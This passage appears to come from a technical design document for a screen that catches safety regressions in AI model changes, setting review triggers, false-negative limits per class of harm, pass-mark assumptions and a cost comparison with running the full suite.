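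7. **Review.** We expect about ten misses a quarter. If nightly runs and audits find more than 15, we lower the pass mark and validate the screen again. We also revalidate it after any change to the base model, training method, tools, judge or full suite.

| Class of harm | Examples | Highest false-negative rate | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Weapons that could kill many people, sexual abuse of children | Not screened, because all items run every time | None |
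| Serious | Self-harm, medical advice, fraud | 10% | At least 46 regressions with no more than one miss |
| Moderate | Insults, mildly biased answers | 30% | At least 14 regressions with no more than one miss |

The team chose the pass marks by estimating how often those marks would flag a harmless change. It assumed that 6% of informative items and 3% of rotating items give different results between runs, and that each quota item fails 0.5% of the time. Under those assumptions, the three rules together flag about 5% of harmless changes. The rule for critical items stops another 2% if each of those items fails once in 10,000 tries. About three changes a day fall one item short and go to a reviewer.

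With an overall false-negative rate of 20%, using the screen would cost about $1 million a year, compared with $5 million for running the full suite on every change. The $1 million covers running the screen, handling flagged changes, testing critical items, nightly runs, audits and searches for bad changes.
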